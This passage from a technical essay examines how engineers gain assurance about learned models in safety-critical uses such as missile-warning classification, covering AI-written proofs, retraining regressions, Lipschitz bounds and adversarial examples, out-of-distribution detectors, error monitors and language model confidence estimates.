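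So the third premise is false for some learned models and true for others. ACAS Xu has meaningful inputs and a table of advice to compare its outputs with, so proofs can cover its untested inputs as they can for a program. The track classifier is an intermediate case. Engineers could check that it never labels a slowly drifting object a missile, but only if someone had first considered that it might encounter objects such as balloons.

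### Proofs written by AI

AI is making proofs about software easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications from a collection of more than 12,000 and asked them to write both a program and a proof that it met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in a version of Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

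A separate program checks such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to trust the specification, and a proof would not have supplied the sentence missing from the Mars Polar Lander's specification.

AI also helps with verifying networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write a verification program, *vibecheck*, over two months. It took second place in the 2026 competition, where its rivals included tools that research groups had developed for years.

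Making proofs easier to produce helps wherever someone can state what to prove, whether about a program or a small network such as those in ACAS Xu. It does little for a model that recognises missiles in images, because correct behaviour is hard to specify. As engineers prove more programs correct, the gap in assurance between such a model and ordinary software will probably widen. A language model could suggest specifications, but engineers would still need to judge whether each one described what they wanted.

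### Repair and retraining

The Mars Polar Lander's software needed only a one-line repair, and engineers could read the surrounding code to see what else the new line would affect. Adding a line of code would not fix a classifier that mislabels balloons, and retraining it on labelled balloons may alter every parameter. Kästner warns in *Risk and Planning for Mistakes* that "fixing" one mistake in a model may cause others.

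A *negative flip* occurs when an old model answers an input correctly and its replacement does not. A rise in average accuracy can hide many negative flips. Suppose the old classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test tracks correctly and the new one labels 9,600 correctly. The new classifier may have corrected 100 errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 300 and made 200 new ones. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie and colleagues measured negative flips between old and new language models and found them across the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

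Repairs to programs can also introduce faults, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed. Software teams guard against this with regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change, and developers of learned models can do the same. Kästner suggests a separate set of especially important inputs on which a new model must do very well, such as the command "call mom" for a voice assistant. This protects the inputs in the set, but answers to unfamiliar inputs may still change unnoticed, as the results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest.

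Engineers can avoid retraining the model by adding a written rule around it. A rule that rejects any object drifting at 35 kilometres would correct the balloon error without changing the answers for any other track. The rule is ordinary program code, so this repair is as local as any other software fix. For images, however, nobody may be able to write such a rule.

Another method changes the model's parameters as little as possible. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur show how to adjust a single layer so that the network provably gives the right answers for a chosen list of inputs, or for whole regions of inputs. The guarantee does not cover other inputs, and the repair may change the labels the network gives them.

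Retraining a model can also undo earlier safety work. Ryan and McDermid point out that it may substantially shift the conditions in which the model works. Engineers who had built safety measures around the old gaps would then have to find the new ones, and might have to redesign parts of the surrounding system. Ryan and McDermid recommend retraining only when a gap is dangerous enough and no other measure deals with it better.

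## Whether nearby inputs behave alike

A learned model might be easier to trust than a program in one respect, because its scores usually change gradually as its input changes. Engineers rely on gradual change whenever they test a physical structure.

Suppose an engineer puts loads of 10, 12 and 14 tonnes on a steel beam and measures how far it sags. The sag is a *continuous* function of the load, meaning it has no jumps, and the engineer knows from the properties of steel that each extra tonne adds at most, say, half a millimetre. Every load between 10 and 14 tonnes is within one tonne of a tested load, so the engineer can use the three measurements to estimate the sag at any load in that range, such as 13 tonnes, to within half a millimetre.

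Any steel beam will fail under enough weight, sometimes suddenly. But it fails when one quantity, the stress in the steel, gets too high, and engineers can calculate how close a given load comes to causing that.

### Jumps in programs

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, blamed a lack of continuity for much of software's unreliability. A system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", Parnas wrote, as long as its parts stay within their normal operating range. Older machines with switches and relays jumped between states, but they had few enough that engineers could test them all. Software also jumps between states, and it has a vast number of them.

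The Mars Polar Lander's software probably stopped the engines too early because of a small difference in its input. A false signal lasting a few milliseconds longer could produce two positive sensor readings instead of one, and two were enough to stop the engines.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers cannot assume continuity when they validate software. Ariane 5 is a partial exception to their view that software failures come from combinations of events and not from high stress. A single quantity, related to horizontal velocity, exceeded its limit, much as the load on a beam might. But a beam's designers know beforehand to check the load, whereas a program may hold thousands of values, any of which might have an unnoticed limit.

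Later researchers qualified the claim that programs lack continuity. In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), Dick Hamlet proposed definitions of continuity for software and showed how engineers can sometimes establish it. He also pointed out that many useful tasks are themselves discontinuous, so a jump in a program's output is not a fault when the specification requires it. For example, if the written rule for missiles puts the boundary at 100 kilometres, the label has to change there.

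Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, answered Parnas with a method for proving that a program is continuous. A program that sorts numbers contains many branches, yet its output never jumps. If each number in the input changes by at most 1, each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. For example, 7, 3, 5 sorts to 3, 5, 7, and 6, 4, 5 sorts to 4, 5, 6. This is because a branch causes no jump if both sides give the same result at the point where the program switches between them.

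Some programs are continuous in one output and not in another. If the roads on a map become slightly longer or shorter, the length of the shortest route changes only slightly, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but their method identifies continuous parts of a program.

### Continuous scores and clustered errors

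A standard neural network multiplies, adds and applies functions such as ReLU and softmax. Each of these steps is continuous, so their composition is too. A small enough change in the input therefore changes the track classifier's scores only slightly.

The classifier's label jumps from "missile" to "aircraft" at some point, but the two labels have equal scores there, so neither can exceed 50 per cent. If a missile's track gradually changed into an aircraft's, the confidence score would have to fall to 50 per cent or less on the way. The written rule has no such zone of low confidence. The zone's usefulness depends on its width, but continuity sets no minimum width, so the zone could be so narrow that no real track ever falls inside it.

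Continuity also suggests that a model's errors cluster. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, argue that any input to a typical model has a great many close neighbours, so a wrong answer usually has many similar wrong answers around it. They do not measure these clusters, but they give them as a reason not to judge a testing method by the number of errors it finds.

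Failures cluster in programs as well as in learned models, which helps testers of both because a large cluster is easier to hit than a single point. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop examined 30 known faults in two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each fault, Bishop mapped the failures in 15 two-dimensional slices through the possible inputs, around a point where the program was known to fail. The failures from every fault filled connected regions, or "blobs". Typically, the program switched between two calculations at slightly the wrong boundary, so it failed on every input between the correct boundary and the actual one.

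When Bishop chose every input independently, a program's chance of failure stayed constant. But if each input was a small step from the last, as with readings from a real reactor, a program that had just recovered from a failure was still close to the blob of inputs that caused it, and so was more likely to fail again. Bishop warns that the application was fairly simple and that developers had found many of the faults early, so faults that remain once software is in service may be different. Even so, failures can cluster in conventional software as well as in learned models.

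### Gradual decline in accuracy

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University makes the best-known case for a practical advantage in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). He disputes the common description of AI as brittle, meaning that it works well within certain bounds and breaks readily outside them. The best image classifiers of the time made more than one error in a hundred within their bounds, far too many for a safety-critical component, and their accuracy fell gradually outside them.

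Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and black squares that hid part of the picture, each at ten levels of severity. Five standard networks then classified the results without retraining. Under one common kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small squares reduced accuracy more than one large square covering the same area. Some declines were sudden. Two of the networks tolerated noise comparatively well, and two others tolerated changes in brightness comparatively well.

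For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a transcription program. On one set of newspaper sentences read aloud, it got 3.1 per cent of words wrong, against 5.0 per cent for human transcribers. On real recordings with background noise, it got 21.6 per cent wrong, against 11.8 per cent for the humans. The program lost more accuracy than the humans did, but it still got most words right. Its training data may have included similar noise, so these recordings were perhaps not very unfamiliar.

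The same doubt now applies to blurred photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained on images from the web have already seen plenty of blur and noise. So they invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and tested 58 vision models on them. Nineteen people classified a sample of the same images in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas in earlier studies people usually did better.

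This is good evidence that models can cope with unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence that their accuracy declines gradually. Li, Klein and colleagues chose the severity levels so that accuracy would fall step by step, from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Separately, Lehmann and colleagues added simulated cloud to satellite images and found a steep decline, with average accuracy down by more than half at the middle level.

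Researchers can sometimes predict such a decline without knowing the right answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, first on familiar inputs and then on shifted ones. If these two rates, plotted for many pairs, fall on a straight line, the models' accuracies tend to fall on the same line, and testers can use it to estimate accuracy on shifted inputs.

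Models that do better on familiar data do not always do better on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can make the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting how well a model will do on shifted data. It found that they failed on datasets in which some groups of inputs break a strong but misleading correlation, such as the one between an animal and its usual background.

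### How small changes add up

Continuity alone was not enough for the beam. The engineer also needed to know that each tonne adds at most half a millimetre. Mathematicians call the smallest such limit the *Lipschitz constant*. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K × |x₁ − x₂|

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which the difference between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between their inputs. It is 1 for the sorting program and at most half a millimetre per tonne for the beam. When K is small, a few tests reveal a great deal about how the function behaves on the inputs between them. Even a continuous function can change almost completely between two neighbouring tests if K is huge.

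For a model with many inputs, K can be large even when every number inside the model is small. Suppose a model has 100,000 inputs, about as many as a small colour photograph has, and multiplies each by a weight before adding up the results. The weights are positive or negative and have an average size of 0.02. Now move every input by 0.01, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative:

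1. Each input changes the output by 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002.
2. All the changes have the same sign, so none cancel.
3. The output moves by 100,000 × 0.0002, or 20.

If the output is the gap between two logits, a change of 20 would turn a gap of 3 in favour of the right label into a gap of 17 in favour of the wrong one, with a confidence score above 99.9999 per cent. The model is still continuous, and its Lipschitz constant is 2,000 when the distance between inputs is measured by the largest change to any one input.

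Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every weight has a size of 0.02 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.06. A tester could therefore try thousands of random changes to a photograph and conclude that the model is very stable near that photograph.

This sum explains much about adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014) that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy traced the effect to this kind of sum, in which many tiny changes add up. Real networks have many layers, but a ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so the same arithmetic applies as long as the altered image stays in the same region as the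 original.

Developers can reduce the problem by including adversarial examples in the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models trained this way, the newest from 2024. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image collections. An attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or up to 4 for ImageNet.

| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
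|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Even the best of these models can be wrong on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images after changes of about 3 per cent in each value. The true error rates may be higher, because other attacks might succeed where the tested ones failed. Only a local robustness proof could rule this out. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On average, the models scored between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points lower on these than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

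A more direct remedy is to limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for a small image classifier in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Its bound was about 15, compared with about 7,600 for an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy. The constrained classifier kept more of its accuracy as the adversarial changes grew.

The method worked less well for a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. Standard self-attention, one of a transformer's components, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the researchers had to modify it. With a bound of 10, their largest model predicted the next piece of text correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too high to rule anything out. The true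 constant may be far lower, since Newhouse and colleagues calculated the bound by combining the worst case for every component, and the numbers inside the model stayed small on real text. But engineers need a limit they can prove, and the exact constant is very hard to compute.

In these examples, how far the output moves depends heavily on the number of inputs. The track classifier takes a short list of numbers. With only three inputs, the same weights and the same change of 0.01 would move the output by 0.0006. A small model like this could have larger weights, but engineers have a much better chance of proving a useful bound for it than for a model that reads images.

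Lohn considers deliberate attacks partly separate from safety certification. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Natural conditions such as snow are not designed to confuse a camera. The calculation with random changes supports this view for random noise, but many natural changes are not random in this sense. A badly adjusted sensor, for example, may brighten every pixel at once, and the effect then depends on how closely the positive and negative weights balance. In nuclear early warning, an adversary may well try to deceive the sensors. Parnas noted that missile defence software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance.

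### Average accuracy and single inputs

Average accuracy can decline gradually even if a model fails suddenly on every input. Suppose each of a thousand photographs has its own level of blur at which the classifier abruptly switches to a wrong label. If these levels are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a hundred photographs fail at each level, and average accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to zero. A graph of average accuracy does not show which photographs will fail next. A photograph may also have more than one such level, since the classifier could be right at level 3, wrong at level 4 and right again at level 5.

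Averages can also hide groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, studied Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Ordinary training produced a model with high average accuracy but only 57 per cent on its worst group. Kumar then applied the same small change to all the training pictures. Labels flipped far more often for birds against the unusual background than for the rest, an instability that a test on typical pictures would have missed.

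For some purposes, the average error rate matters most. A company that sorts millions of photographs can estimate its total errors with the method O'Brien and colleagues used for their simulated robot. Lohn proposes a similar method for certification, with required failure rates for inputs at several distances from the training data.

A model with good average accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can still far exceed a limit of one failure in a million uses. If one input in a thousand is novel and the model answers 80 per cent of those correctly, novel inputs alone cause about 200 failures in every million uses. Lohn's figures show that models fall far short of such standards on familiar inputs too. A classifier that processes ten images a second would have to make no more than one error in about 36 million images to meet even the lowest numerical level in aviation, one failure per thousand hours.

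A safety argument about one catastrophic output needs a limit on what the component will do with any single input, tested or not. Nuclear weapon designers have such a limit for the capacitor that must fail before the strong link does. Continuity would provide one for a learned model if engineers could prove a small Lipschitz constant and had tested an input close enough to the new one. It provides no such limit for the balloon, because no tested track is close to the balloon's. It only makes it likely that the classifier will also label other balloons on similar tracks as missiles.

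## How warning signals are computed and how well they work

Since nothing about the classifier limits its output for a balloon, engineers may try to detect the balloon and disregard the label. A warning signal can answer one of three questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the model is unsure which label fits, and whether the answer is wrong. The answers can differ for the same track:

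| Track | Unfamiliar? | Model unsure? | Label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile that at first moves like an aircraft | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A missile seen by a new, noisier sensor | Yes | No | No |
| A balloon labelled "missile" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A satellite on a rocket that used to carry warheads | No | No | Yes |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the balloon but miss the satellite, and it would flag the noisy sensor unnecessarily. A signal that measured only the model's uncertainty would miss the wrong labels in the last two rows.

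### Thresholds and measures

Most warning signals are numerical scores. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, point out that a score is not enough in practice, because the system has to decide whether to accept an input. Engineers therefore set a threshold. If a higher score means a more familiar input, the detector raises an alarm when the score is below the threshold.

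Researchers commonly report two measures of such a detector:

- *FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold lets 95 per cent of familiar inputs through. The name stands for "false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate", and a "positive" here is an accepted input. Lower is better, and a random score gives 95 per cent.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

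For example, suppose four familiar tracks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two balloons score 0.6 and 0.3. The track scores higher in seven of the eight track-balloon pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept most OOD inputs at the threshold engineers choose.

### Scores from the model's output

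The simplest signal is the confidence score itself, which researchers call the *maximum softmax probability*:

s(x) = max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

It is 0.926 both for the missile with logits 4, 1 and 0.5 and for the balloon with logits −2, −5 and −5.5. The *energy score* also reflects how high the logits are overall, which softmax ignores. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

s(x) = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

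This gives about 4.1 for the missile and −1.9 for the balloon, so a threshold of zero would separate them. But ordinary training does not force a balloon's logits to be low, because adding the same number to all three logits leaves the training penalty unchanged. If the balloon's logits were 8, 5 and 4.5, its energy score would be about 8.1, and the balloon would look more familiar than the missile.

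Li and colleagues tested such scores on pictures of new classes, close-ups of textures, and photographs of plants, and found that the scores accepted most of these OOD images. Across their 14 ImageNet models, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5 per cent. On the new classes, ResNet-18, a small network, accepted 83 per cent of the images by maximum softmax probability. The largest model, a version of DINOv2, accepted 56 per cent by that score and 47 per cent by energy.

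One reason for these results is that familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so low confidence in any one label is justified. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with pictures of new classes, the AUROC was around 0.6. Models can also be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs. Striped textures are not an ImageNet class, but models were so confident about them that the scores did no better than chance at telling them from familiar photographs.

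### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the labels and measures how far an input is from the training data. Distances between raw images mean little, since moving an object a few pixels changes many of the numbers. Researchers therefore usually take the *features*, the list of numbers that a network computes just before the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* then works as follows:

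1. Run every training example through the network and record its features.
2. Calculate the average features μ of each class, and a table Σ of how the features vary around those averages and how they vary together.
3. For a new input with features h, calculate D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) for each class and keep the smallest value.

The table Σ corrects for features that naturally vary more than others. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of (difference ÷ standard deviation)² over all features. Suppose a track differs from the average missile by 2 on each of two features, whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The first adds 1 to D² and the second adds 16.

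This measure did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537, when Li and colleagues gave images of dogs to a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, although the classifier labelled 95 per cent of familiar images correctly. No formula based on the classifier's features could have done much better at detecting the dogs, because their features overlapped with those of the familiar images.

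The distance can fail to reveal an unfamiliar input even when the features contain the necessary information. Suppose a network has 512 unrelated features, each following a bell curve. D² for familiar inputs then averages 512 and typically varies by about 32. If a balloon differs on only ten features, by enough to add 20 to D², the increase is smaller than the ordinary variation. If D² were computed from those ten features alone, it would average 10 for familiar inputs and vary by about 4.5, so the extra 20 would be obvious, but engineers would have to know which ten to use.

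Li and colleagues measured both problems. They first trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector could not do because its designers would not have the OOD images. The classifier's remaining errors showed how much the two sets of features overlapped. They then recalculated the Mahalanobis distance using only the feature combinations that best separated the two sets. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than ten percentage points across four models. For one of those models, the combinations that worked best for new classes worsened the detection of textures and plants.

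Larger models reduced the overlap, but slowly. For the largest DINOv2 model and pictures of new classes, even the linear classifier with access to the OOD images fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they call the error irreducible for any method that uses these features, since a more complex classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. Practical detectors did even worse because they had no access to the OOD images.

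### Disagreement among models

Engineers can also train a *deep ensemble*, a group of models that differ only in their random starting values, and compare the models' answers. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained this way can behave alike on ordinary test data but differently on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement might reveal an unfamiliar input.

To measure disagreement, researchers use entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and one bit when two labels have half each. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

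H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The average entropy of the separate predictions is the *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The disagreement is the *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Suppose four models consider only "missile" and "aircraft":

| Probability of "missile" from the four models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
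|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50 per cent in both of the first two rows, but the models disagree only in the second. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty would therefore not go off for a familiar but ambiguous track, which is an advantage over the confidence score. If all four models have learned to rule out aircraft by height and satellites by speed, as in the last row, they all classify the balloon as a missile, just as separately written programs can fail together on the same hard input.

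Adding familiar data can weaken this signal. Each new example rules out some settings of the parameters, so the models that still fit the data become more alike. With unlimited data from the training distribution, and a design in which only one setting fits, epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input, including balloons, which the classifier has no label for.

Li and colleagues tested a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. Instead of training an ensemble, they estimated a range of plausible parameters for the last layer. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a single model. The effect may be weaker in whole networks, because D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that many different models can fit even a large dataset equally well.

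### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, without labels. Some generative models can estimate p(x), the probability density of an input x under the training distribution, and a detector can raise an alarm when p(x) is low. The model has to learn features that describe missiles, not just those that distinguish them from aircraft, so this approach might seem to solve the problem with cats and dogs.

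A low density does not by itself mean that an input came from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it did are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

The generative model estimates only the denominator of the ratio, which is the input's probability density among familiar data. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar and OOD values follow bell curves of the same width, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A model that learns the familiar curve perfectly gives −3 and 3 the same suspicion score, although −3 almost certainly comes from the familiar curve. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that scores higher values as more suspicious reaches 0.92, the best possible, but its designer would have to know that OOD values tend to be higher.

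Density also depends on how a quantity is recorded. Suppose the density of tracks is 0.02 per kilometre at a height of 1 kilometre and 0.002 at 30 kilometres, so the higher track looks ten times as unusual. If engineers record the natural logarithm of height instead, they must multiply each density by the height. The densities become 0.02 and 0.06, so the lower track now looks more unusual, although neither object has changed.

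A generative model that fits its training data better is not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a statistical model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well, its detection of new classes steadily improved. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, did reasonably well at detecting plants but failed badly on textures. It was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it could often accurately reconstruct texture images after the researchers added noise to them, so those images did not register as unusual.

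### The case for detectors

Li and colleagues conclude that using ordinary classifiers to detect out-of-distribution inputs is fundamentally misguided. They show that such detectors can fail in principle and that common ones often fail in tests. But a detector may be useful if its inputs differ greatly from the training data, if the model behind it is large enough, or if its designers have good examples of the inputs it should detect.

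Very different inputs are much easier to detect. Researchers call them far OOD, as opposed to near OOD inputs such as a new breed of dog shown to a model trained on other breeds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds a fine-grained category for subtler differences, such as those between medical conditions that look alike. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on 14 older collections of OOD images and a new one of their own. For EVA02, an accurate recent classifier, the best detector on each of five collections gave these results:

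| OOD images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Detectors appear to fail on older collections partly because several of those collections contain pictures of ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts these pictures scores worse. On a combined set of 2,715 images from which researchers had removed such pictures, the best detector wrongly accepted only 12.2 per cent.

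Other features of these tests make detectors look better than they are. A different method did best on each of the first four collections in the table, but engineers cannot choose the best method without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. EVA02 had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for models trained this way, because the supposedly unfamiliar pictures resembled pictures in their training data.

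Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's test data that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. The collection is unusually hard because people had once accepted every picture as an example of a familiar class. Each of eight classifiers, tested with 21 detectors, accepted at least 64.4 per cent of the pictures as familiar. The best model had 6.7 billion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the smallest, which accepted 80.2 per cent.

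Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can help. In *outlier exposure*, developers add a second collection of images and a penalty for being confident about them:

total penalty = penalty on familiar images + λ × penalty on outliers

The outlier penalty is smallest when the model gives every label the same probability, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Diers and Pigorsch cite evidence that models trained this way also detect kinds of outlier that were absent from their training. Li and colleagues confirmed this in most of their tests with new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they had used as outliers. The training also cut accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10 per cent, because the model had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of pictures.

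Models that link images with text offer another way to describe what is unfamiliar. A detector can compare a picture with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names, such as "balloon" or "flare". It then calculates

s(x) = similarity to familiar names / (similarity to familiar names + similarity to other names)

Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which produced a list of about 19,600 names. With this list, eight image-and-text models had an average FPR@95 of 58.6 per cent on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 74.6 per cent with a list from a general dictionary. The best result, with both lists combined, was 51.2 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8 per cent and the best to 6.0 per cent. The models could recognise most of the objects when given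 their names, but a list can still omit something, just as the requirement for the early-warning radar omitted the Moon.

Such models also depend on having been trained on similar material. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors based on CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, on industrial photographs of almonds. CLIP did poorly both at classifying the familiar images and at detecting OOD ones. Infrared and radar data may pose the same difficulty, because they make up little of the public data these models train on. A model's size alone does not ensure correct answers on unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (2026) asked ten leading vision-language models questions that random guessing would get right half the time. All ten did much worse on the hardest OOD images than on familiar ones, and some scored below 50 per cent.

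### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

FPR@95 and AUROC do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60 per cent:

- It misses about 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and catches 40.
- It raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the 999,900 familiar inputs, or about 50,000.
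- Only about one alarm in 1,250 is for an OOD input.

A much better detector hardly reduces the total. With the 1.2 per cent that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for plants, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100, but the threshold would still produce about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 500 would be for an OOD input. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to catch nearly all the OOD inputs while rejecting only about one familiar input in 10,000.

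Engineers can lower the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will miss more OOD inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width. An FPR@95 of 60 per cent then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. If engineers allow only one false alarm per thousand familiar inputs, the million inputs will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the detector will catch four or five of the 100 OOD inputs.

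The burden also depends on the number of inputs. Space Force personnel track about 6,500 potential missile events a month, according to Sodders. With the same detector and the same share of OOD inputs, they would get about 325 false alarms a month, or 11 a day, which a team might be able to review. But the detector would catch an OOD input only about once every four months, with about 1,250 false alarms for each one caught.

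### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should flag inputs the model will get wrong, whether or not they are familiar. They call this *out-of-model-scope* detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, and a perfect monitor returns 0 for inputs in that set and 1 for all others. Unlike a perfect out-of-distribution monitor, this one has to change when the model changes.

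To show the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor by giving it the true origin of every image. They used two network designs and 27 OOD collections, split equally among new classes, altered images (such as blurred ones) and adversarial examples. In most of the tests with new classes, the perfect OOD monitor missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the other tests. It also rejected many altered images that the model had labelled correctly. For example, when the researchers made familiar photographs moderately brighter, one network's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but the network still labelled more than 80 per cent of them correctly.

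The share of errors that a perfect OOD monitor catches depends heavily on how accurate the model is on familiar inputs. Suppose again that 100 inputs in a million are OOD and that the model gets all of them wrong. If it also mislabels 5 per cent of familiar inputs, it makes about 50,100 errors, and the monitor catches 0.2 per cent of them. If it mislabels one familiar input in a million, the kind of rate that nuclear safety requires, it makes about 101 errors, and the monitor catches 99 per cent.

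Guérin and colleagues also compared six practical monitors. The ranking changed when they counted the network errors each monitor caught instead of the OOD inputs, so a developer who relied on OOD results could choose the wrong one. One of the monitors draws a boundary around the features of the training data. Networks mislabel some of their training examples, and these examples often have unusual features that stretch the boundary. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with no loss of precision.

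The new goal is clearer but no easier to reach. If a classifier has only two labels, a perfect error detector would make it perfect, since the operator could switch the label whenever the alarm sounded. Detecting every error is therefore at least as hard as the original task. Researchers can also measure a monitor's success only on inputs whose correct labels they know, so a good result on blurred photographs and house numbers does not show that the monitor would catch the balloon.

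### Signals from language models

Language models calculate probabilities, so researchers can compute warning scores for them as they do for classifiers. Li and colleagues tried this with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BART was right about 96 per cent of the time on familiar examples, but at the usual threshold it accepted as familiar at least 95 per cent of examples from a collection based on image captions. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because the caption examples use the same three labels as the training data and BART could have answered many of them correctly.

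Large modern models train on so much text that it is often hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar to them. Researchers therefore mostly ask whether an answer is likely to be wrong.

The easiest way to get a warning signal is to ask the model how confident it is. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), using short factual questions with a single right answer. Stated confidence was higher on average for correct answers, but every model they tested was overconfident. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

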